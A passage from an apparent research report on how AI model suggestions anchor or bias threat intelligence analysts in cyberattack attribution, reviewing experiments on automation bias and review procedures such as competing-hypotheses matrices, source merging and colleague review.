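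The overlap is often partial. An assistant may have read the same malware plus an old report the analyst didn't know about. If the report favours A by 2 to 1, the analyst should raise their confidence in A to 86%, then lower it to 50% after seeing the server records. So the analyst needs to know which sources the assistant used as well as which name it gave.

A mathematical model in Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, shows how easily researchers can overlook double counting. It treats a decision as a product of three terms:

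Final odds = (strength of evidence)^α × (strength of AI's answer)^β × (starting odds)^γ

For an unbiased person, all three exponents are 1. A person who anchors on the AI has a β above 1 and gives its answer too much weight. However, the formula is based on the assumption that people perceive the evidence and the AI's answer as independent. In the example above they aren't independent, and the correct β is 0. An analyst with a β of 1 would count as unbiased under the formula but would still end up at 92%.

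### Crowd workers and an unreliable AI

Rastogi and colleagues also ran two experiments with online crowd workers, who predicted whether students would pass a class from facts such as past failures and weekly study time. In the first, 47 people practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on screen. The researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy on these students to 58%.

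Participants disagreed with the AI's reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that more time helps people move away from an anchor. The result was barely statistically significant, and nobody did the task without the AI, so people may simply make more mistakes when they have 10 seconds.

The second experiment had 479 participants and did include a group without AI. The researchers withheld three useful facts about each student from the AI but showed them to the participants, who therefore had a realistic chance of correcting it.

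| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 43.8% | 61.9% |

The first and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because both groups had 25 seconds for the cases in the middle column. Wrong advice raised the error rate by 24 percentage points. Extra time alone had almost no effect, which weakens the conclusion from the first experiment. Participants did better when they could also see that the AI's confidence was low, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

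Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, since the AI helped when it was right.

### Pathologists

The study by Rosbach and colleagues is more relevant in one respect, because its 28 participants were experts doing a task from their own work. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

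The experts' second estimates were close to a weighted average of their first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without. It was 0.74 when the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts evidently had some ability to recognise bad advice, but they still gave it some weight.

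On average, the AI made the experts more accurate. However, in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who started on the right side of an important threshold moved to the wrong side, in line with the AI's mistake. In another 29, the AI's correct estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right side.

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Experts often give a different answer when they see an image again, so some of the 38 reversals could have happened without any advice. An expert whose first estimate was far too high would also tend to give a lower one the second time, and so appear to follow an AI that was closer to the truth. Nobody did the second round without AI, so the study could not measure how much the answers would have changed anyway.

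Pathologists with more experience relied on the AI less. Senior threat intelligence analysts might also be harder to anchor, but pathologists can sometimes learn whether they were right, so they may have learned more from experience than analysts do.

### Cadets and the value of knowing the task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

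In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets followed it.

They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public had also taken part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

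Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to members of the public.

The paper reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This seems to be a counting error. The number of cadet trials, 516, roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so many of the people who "rejected" right advice had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

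Research on other tasks also suggests that participants' knowledge and motivation matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used crowd workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Expertise doesn't always prevent the bias, though, since the pathologists gave some weight to the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own.

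### Experiments on cyber attribution and digital evidence

A few experiments have studied how people judge cyberattacks without an AI model. *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations* (Gomez, 2019) used short fictional scenarios to investigate why decision-makers fail to take in available information about cyber operations. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that when it is unclear who was behind an attack, members of the public rely on their existing political views of the suspected country.

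This research shows that a name can lead people to draw on other beliefs they associate with it. If an assistant names a group that analysts link to Russia, readers may fill gaps in the evidence with what they already think about Russia. Threat intelligence analysts know far more about attackers than the public does, so they have better reasons for their expectations but also more material for building a convincing story.

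The closest study of professional investigators is by Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, they gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same computer files and scenario, a leak of confidential information. A control group received nothing else. Each of the others also read something that suggested the suspect was innocent, weakly suggested guilt (the suspect had sided with workers in a wage dispute) or strongly suggested guilt (the suspect had confessed).

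Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 selected traces each examiner reported. Examiners who had read that the suspect was probably innocent found the fewest, and those given the weak hint of guilt found the most. Those told of a confession found about as many as the control group. A hint may give examiners a reason to look for proof, while a confession may make the search seem less necessary.

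This is evidence that background information can change what trained investigators find in identical files, and that a suggestion doesn't always make people look less carefully. An assistant's tentative "possibly Sandworm" might make an analyst search harder, though perhaps only for evidence about Sandworm. The results are uncertain because each group had only about 13 examiners, and those who had received the same information often disagreed.

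### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

Collins argues that Rastogi and colleagues were wrong to call their result anchoring bias. They had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and backed this up with practice cases. Someone who believes that should usually follow the AI, which means following some of its mistakes. They could avoid those mistakes only by ignoring correct advice as well.

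He also points out that disagreement rates can't show how participants reached their answers. A participant who agreed with the AI might have anchored on its answer, starting from it and adjusting too little, or might have decided to defer to the AI unless something looked obviously wrong, which isn't anchoring.

Collins thinks that people more often adjust too much. He cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. He also found, in data from another experiment, that one group of people who could change an algorithm's forecasts made them less accurate.

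Collins's criticism of the experiments is largely right, but one result from the second is harder to explain. The AI was right 60% of the time overall and 70% of the time when its confidence was high. Half of the cases were high-confidence and half were low-confidence, so it must have been right only about 50% of the time when its confidence was low, no better than a coin toss. Yet it still pulled people towards its mistakes in those cases, even after the researchers had labelled its confidence "low". Collins could reply that participants had no way of knowing how low it was. A "low-confidence" prediction from an AI that is 85% accurate might reasonably sound like one that is right 70% of the time.

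The argument that people should defer more to AI is weaker for attribution than for exam results. Without an accuracy figure for the assistant, an analyst can't know how much deference is reasonable. The assistant may also be repeating evidence the analyst has already used. Even if following the assistant is the best choice for each analyst, it can be bad for the people who read their reports. If five teams ask the same assistant and all publish its answer, readers will mistake one attribution for five independent ones and be too confident in it.

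### Data that would settle the question

Changing the order of the evidence would test for anchoring more cleanly than counting how often people follow wrong advice. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same case file and the same suggested name, showing the name to one group before they read the file and to the other group after. Both groups would end up with the same information, so their average confidence in the suspect should be the same, however accurate the assistant is. If the name-first group ended at 70% and the name-last group at 55%, sensible reliance on good advice couldn't explain the 15-point gap.

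Such an experiment would be feasible. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 45 analysts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* had 167 participants. Analysts who see the name last might also give too much weight to what they read most recently, so a third group that never sees a name would help show which order caused the distortion.

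A version of the wheel experiment could isolate anchoring even more strictly. Researchers could show analysts a group's name in a sample question on the assistant's start page, with a note that the software had picked it at random. If analysts then named that group more often, the influence could not be a reasonable response to evidence.

Researchers could distinguish anchoring from double counting by asking participants how confident they are at every stage. A jump in confidence after the assistant repeats known evidence would indicate double counting, and too small a drop after strong contrary evidence would indicate anchoring. This requires cases in which the strength of each clue is known. Real cases rarely have agreed probabilities, so researchers would probably need to invent the groups and tell participants how often each one uses a given tool, which would make the task less realistic.

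To find out how much analysts should rely on an assistant, researchers would also need to measure its accuracy on cases with a reliable answer, such as those where a court or a defector later identified the attackers. Famous old cases would be unsuitable because the answer may have been in the model's training data. Researchers would have to record which suspect the assistant named while a case was still open, then wait for reliable evidence of who was responsible, which could take years.

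## How teams review model output, and whether the reviews work

A wrong name from an assistant does little harm if somebody catches it before publication. Security teams describe several ways of catching such errors, and intelligence analysts had structured procedures for doubtful judgements long before language models. Researchers have tested some of these checks, though mostly on people in other professions. Opening the sources behind an answer has the best evidence behind it, but it often fails when a wrong answer cites a source that seems to support it.

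### Safeguards in use and safeguards people want

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner and colleagues asked 25 SOC practitioners how to reduce the risks of language models. The practitioners proposed many more measures than they had put into practice.

| Safeguard | Reported practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a colleague | Experienced staff check output by hand | An analyst reviews every assessment |
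| Two-person approval | None reported for model output | Two people agree before release, as with response plans |
| Second model as checker | None reported | One agent points out another's mistakes |
| RAG | One participant | Nearly all participants |
| Training a model on the team's own data | None | A remedy for most risks |
| Limits on data | Rules on what staff may enter; separate servers for each customer | Private hosting, though 19 of the 25 used public cloud models at work |
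| Smaller tasks | One engineer splits work into short, specific requests | Give the model more context |

Only one participant reported using RAG, and used it to train new staff. Another company may use it too, since its searchable knowledge base sounds like the same technique. Somebody still has to confirm that RAG's answers match the documents, so using it doesn't count as a review.

Most participants wanted people to verify output before it takes effect, and they described this as routine practice. The interviews don't show how many claims reviewers check or how many errors they find, and a few participants admitted skipping checks. One CISO's policy bans uncontrolled AI output but doesn't define control. A limit on what the software can do is easier to enforce. For example, the university SOC's Companion couldn't change any systems, regardless of how carefully people used it.

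The miss rates in Microsoft's phishing trial suggest that two-person approval adds less than it seems to if both people start from the model's answer. Using a second model as a reviewer has a similar weakness. It may detect that a hash is too short, but if both models retrieve the same report about Sandworm, their agreement adds no further evidence.

Microsoft's threat research team keeps its experts' corrections to improve its models, but none of the 16 countermeasures in the study was a log of corrections. Most teams have no estimate of how many errors their reviews miss, and a log would help them make one. Suppose reviewers A and B check the same draft separately. A finds 12 errors, B finds 10, and six appear on both lists. B found half of the errors A found, so B probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain.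 This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

### Attribution procedures and where a suggestion belongs

A reviewer can confirm every fact in a report and still doubt the name at the end. Hilt, in *Threat Attribution Framework*, describes how TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, gets from evidence to a name:

1. Analysts sort the evidence under the four headings of the Diamond Model: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim.
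2. They give each common type of evidence a fixed grade. A letter from A to F rates the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates how credibly the evidence points to the actor. A custom malware loader gets A2, repeated attacks on one industry get B2, and a single network address gets only D4.
3. They track the activity under a temporary label, such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, in which "Earth" stands for espionage.
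4. They build the strongest alternative explanation and test it. If they can't rule it out, their confidence doesn't rise.
5. A review board examines the evidence and the alternatives before it approves a permanent name.

TrendAI's word for destructive attacks is "Fire", so its analysts could have tracked the Polish attacks as a SHADOW-FIRE cluster and shared the indicators without choosing between Sandworm and Static Tundra.

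Hilt doesn't list a grade for a name that a model suggests. The analyst should treat the name as one of the explanations to test, and grade the sources behind it. Giving the suggestion its own grade, even the lowest, would count those sources twice. The scale can also mislead, because a credibility grade of 1 means that other sources confirm the information, and copies of one company's claim can be mistaken for confirmation. The board should also know if an assistant was the first to propose the name, so that it can ask which other suspects the team examined.

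TrendAI's test of alternatives draws on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer set out in a 1999 book for the CIA. Analysts draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They rate how far each piece supports or contradicts each explanation, then concentrate on the evidence against. Here is part of a matrix for the Polish attacks, with illustrative ratings from −2 to +2:

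| Evidence | Sandworm | Static Tundra |
|---|---|---|
| The wiper behaves like one of Sandworm's | +1 | 0 |
| Servers and routers match Static Tundra's | −1 | +2 |
| Sandworm had usually acted covertly in Poland | −1 | 0 |

If an assistant names Sandworm, the analyst makes sure that the matrix has a column for Sandworm as a hypothesis, but never enters the assistant's suggestion as a row of evidence. The matrix also requires the analyst to consider an alternative hypothesis, Static Tundra, for every piece of evidence.

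US intelligence agencies also have rules for the finished report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, assess alternatives and explain any change from an earlier judgement. They must also use fixed terms for likelihood, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "almost certain" for 95% to 99%. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but they can borrow from it.

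The directive separates confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is, from likelihood, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. An analyst can write that Sandworm was likely responsible, then say in the next sentence that confidence is low because the evidence comes from one company. The rule is useful, but according to the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined confidence levels, so agencies apply them inconsistently.

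An assistant's role would appear in such a report's description of sources and methods and in its explanation of any changed judgement. An analyst who changed an attribution from Static Tundra to Sandworm after asking an assistant would have to state what new information or reasoning justified the change, and citing only the assistant's answer would look weak in writing.

Official guidance on AI in analysis is still thin. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 that covers how analysts cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI tools. Pangea Research points out that the general directives on analysis and sourcing don't explain how to document the use of an AI tool. ODNI's AI directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers readers to Directive 203 for analytic bias. US agencies therefore rely on general standards that don't mention AI to address any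 bias a model may cause in the analyst.

### Tests of the matrix and of training

MITRE tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) long before analysts had language-model assistants. For *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues recruited 24 people, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. After every 15 pieces, they divided 100 points among three possible causes. Twelve of them filled in an ACH matrix as they read. The early evidence favoured two of the causes, a gun-loading error and sabotage. Much of the evidence against those two came later, so the researchers thought the full set of evidence best supported the third cause, friction.

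Both groups still gave the most points to the loading error, although the average for friction rose from 23 to 32 points among people who used the matrix and fell from 30 to 29 among the others. With only 12 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about 25 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the matrix is useless against anchoring. Participants also disagreed with some of the researchers' ratings, and nobody knows what caused the explosion.

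Participants in the experiment almost never read evidence against an explanation as evidence for it, or the reverse, but they gave more weight to evidence that favoured the explanation they already preferred. The matrix reduced this bias only among people without analysis experience. Among these novices, the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings was 0.19 with the matrix and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with the matrix and 0.18 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the benefit for novices is uncertain, because it comes from a comparison of seven people with five, and the statistical test treated their 108 ratings as independent.

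TrendAI's fixed grades might reduce this kind of bias. An analyst who favours Sandworm can't raise a network address's grade from D4 to B2. But the analyst still chooses which evidence to look for, and Hilt offers no data on whether the grades make attributions more accurate.

Cheikes and colleagues also describe an older study in which Army intelligence analysts sometimes dismissed contrary evidence as deliberate deception. That habit would be hard to correct in threat intelligence, where attackers do plant false evidence. Analysts can at least use a matrix to record what evidence they dismissed and why.

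Training has shown a clearer effect, though on simpler tasks. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) collected usable results from 56 analysts who had helped assess a European country's risks, such as floods and terrorism, and from 116 students. Participants answered questions about how they would test a hypothesis, heard a 15-minute lecture on bias, worked through a case based on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and then answered similar questions.

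The analysts and the students both showed less confirmation bias after the session, and they improved by about the same amount. But the analysts' average score stayed above 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no bias. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the questions. The second test came straight after the session, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted or changed a real risk assessment. Still, at about 40 minutes, the session is short enough to try.

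The study also found no correlation between how biased people thought they were, compared with others, and how biased they were on the test. An analyst who feels immune to an assistant's suggestion may well be wrong, which is a reason not to leave the checking to the analyst alone.

### Sources, explanations and warnings

Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because sources make checking easier. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings do little. In one experiment, a notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its advice. Describing where an AI system tends to fail worked better. A warning that the assistant often overlooks ordinary-looking file paths would therefore probably help more than one that it may be inaccurate.

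Explanations do less harm when the evidence is easy to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations didn't increase over-reliance in a fact-checking experiment. Participants could open two evidence passages for each claim, and 64% of them opened both every time. They knew they were in a study about checking claims, so they were probably more diligent than an analyst with a report due in an hour.

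The form of the evidence also affects how well people judge a chatbot's statements. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's statements about data to the analysis behind them. With these citations, correct statements seemed more accurate to participants than they did with no explanation, and incorrect statements seemed less accurate. Showing the computer code instead did less to expose the incorrect statements. The raw tool results in Google's assistant may therefore be easier to review than a query in a language the reviewer barely knows.

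The most worrying results come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They then saw an assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but the benefit depended heavily on how they judged the sources.

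| | No source seemed to support the assistant | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: switched to the right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The physicians had reason to use the sources as a guide. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported the assistant, the assistant was right 93% of the time, against 66% otherwise. But when they saw support for a wrong answer, they usually abandoned a correct one. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so those questions may also have been harder. Still, the physicians had looked at the sources and judged them, so a rule requiring them to check the citations wouldn't have prevented the errors.

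Checking a citation can also miss a disagreement about attribution. If an assistant names Sandworm and cites ESET's analysis, an analyst who opens the analysis will find that it supports the claim. But an analyst who stops there won't learn that CERT Polska disagrees.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but they tended to treat one agreeing source as enough, and some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no clear link between the two across six chatbots, though six are too few to rule one out. GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers and got 85% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 85% and got 94% right.

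### Recording a judgement first

An analyst can also read the evidence and write down a view before asking the assistant. The order does seem to matter. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchor and some background information, in either order, and then estimated a quantity. On average, estimates moved about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when people saw the anchor first, and 68% when they saw it second. The paper's stated effect size is smaller than these averages imply, but it is in the same direction.

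Writing down a judgement first doesn't stop an unsure analyst from switching to the assistant's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants recorded an answer and their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the least confident participants switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and the most confident did so 36% of the time. Most analysts should have low confidence early in an investigation, so that is when they will be most likely to adopt an assistant's suggestion. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also recorded their answers first, and they still abandoned correct ones.

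The record is still worth keeping because it takes a few minutes and lets a reviewer see how much the assistant changed the analyst's assessment and ask whether the new evidence justified the change.

### One case from suggestion to report

Suppose a bank finds an unknown backdoor on one of its servers. An analyst studies the malware and the logs, then records an initial estimate of who is responsible, with 40% for group A, 35% for group B and 25% for someone else. Group A is slightly ahead because the malware contacted a server that A once used. The analyst then asks an assistant, which names group A and cites five sources, and the analyst opens all five.

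| Cited source | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| A security company's report | The malware resembles A's, with medium confidence |
| A news article | Repeats the company's report |
| Another vendor's profile of A | Cites the same report |
| A database entry | Lists the server the analyst already knew about |
| A government advisory | Describes A's usual methods but not this malware |

The next step is to merge sources that share an origin. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, as quoted in pangearesearch's *Show Your Work*, already tells US analysts to cite "the most original source", so the company's report replaces the article and the profile. The database entry isn't new, and the advisory doesn't cover this malware. That leaves the company's report as the only new evidence among the five citations.

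The analyst decides that the resemblance is twice as likely if A was responsible as if anyone else was. That raises the odds on A from 2:3 to 4:3, or a probability of 57%. If the analyst had treated the five citations as separate pieces of evidence, each that strong, the probability would have been 96%. Under Directive 203, 57% is "likely" and 96% is "almost certain".

A colleague now reviews the malware, the logs and the company's report without seeing the assistant's answer or the analyst's figures. If the colleague ranks group B first, the two should find out which evidence they weighed differently before anyone writes a conclusion. If they broadly agree, they can report that group A was likely responsible and that B remains plausible. They can state low confidence, because the judgement depends on one company's comparison and a server that others may have used. The log contains the first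 judgement, the suggestion, the merged sources and the final figure. A team that used TrendAI's method would probably keep the temporary label.

If the company was wrong about the malware, both reviewers in this procedure would probably repeat its mistake, because they read the same report. To catch the mistake, they would need the malware sample behind the report.

### What the checks cost

Suppose the analyst in that case spends five minutes recording a judgement, 40 minutes on the five sources and 15 minutes merging them and restating the confidence. If the colleague spends another 45 minutes, the total is an hour and three-quarters. If the assistant saved two hours of searching, the team is 15 minutes ahead. If it saved half an hour, the team has lost time, though it may have a better report.

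An analyst without an assistant would also have to read the sources, so some of this checking isn't extra work. The assistant mainly saves time finding them. Figures for time saved that leave out checking, such as SentinelOne's, are too high.

On small tasks, even a short check can take as much time as the model saved. Google's analysts took about a minute less to edit a model's incident summary than to write their own, and opening a single source can take longer than that. ACH also takes time, since rating 60 pieces of evidence against three explanations means filling in 180 cells, though MITRE's participants finished within two hours. Experienced analysts who are short of time should probably open the sources first and keep the ACH matrix for disputed cases, because it helped experienced people little in the experiment.

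Teams need to select which claims to check in a long report. If a draft makes 60 factual claims and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes four hours. A team could instead check the eight claims that the main judgement depends on, plus ten of the other 52 at random, in 72 minutes. If five of those 52 are wrong, the sample has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If the team finds an error in the sample, it should check the rest.
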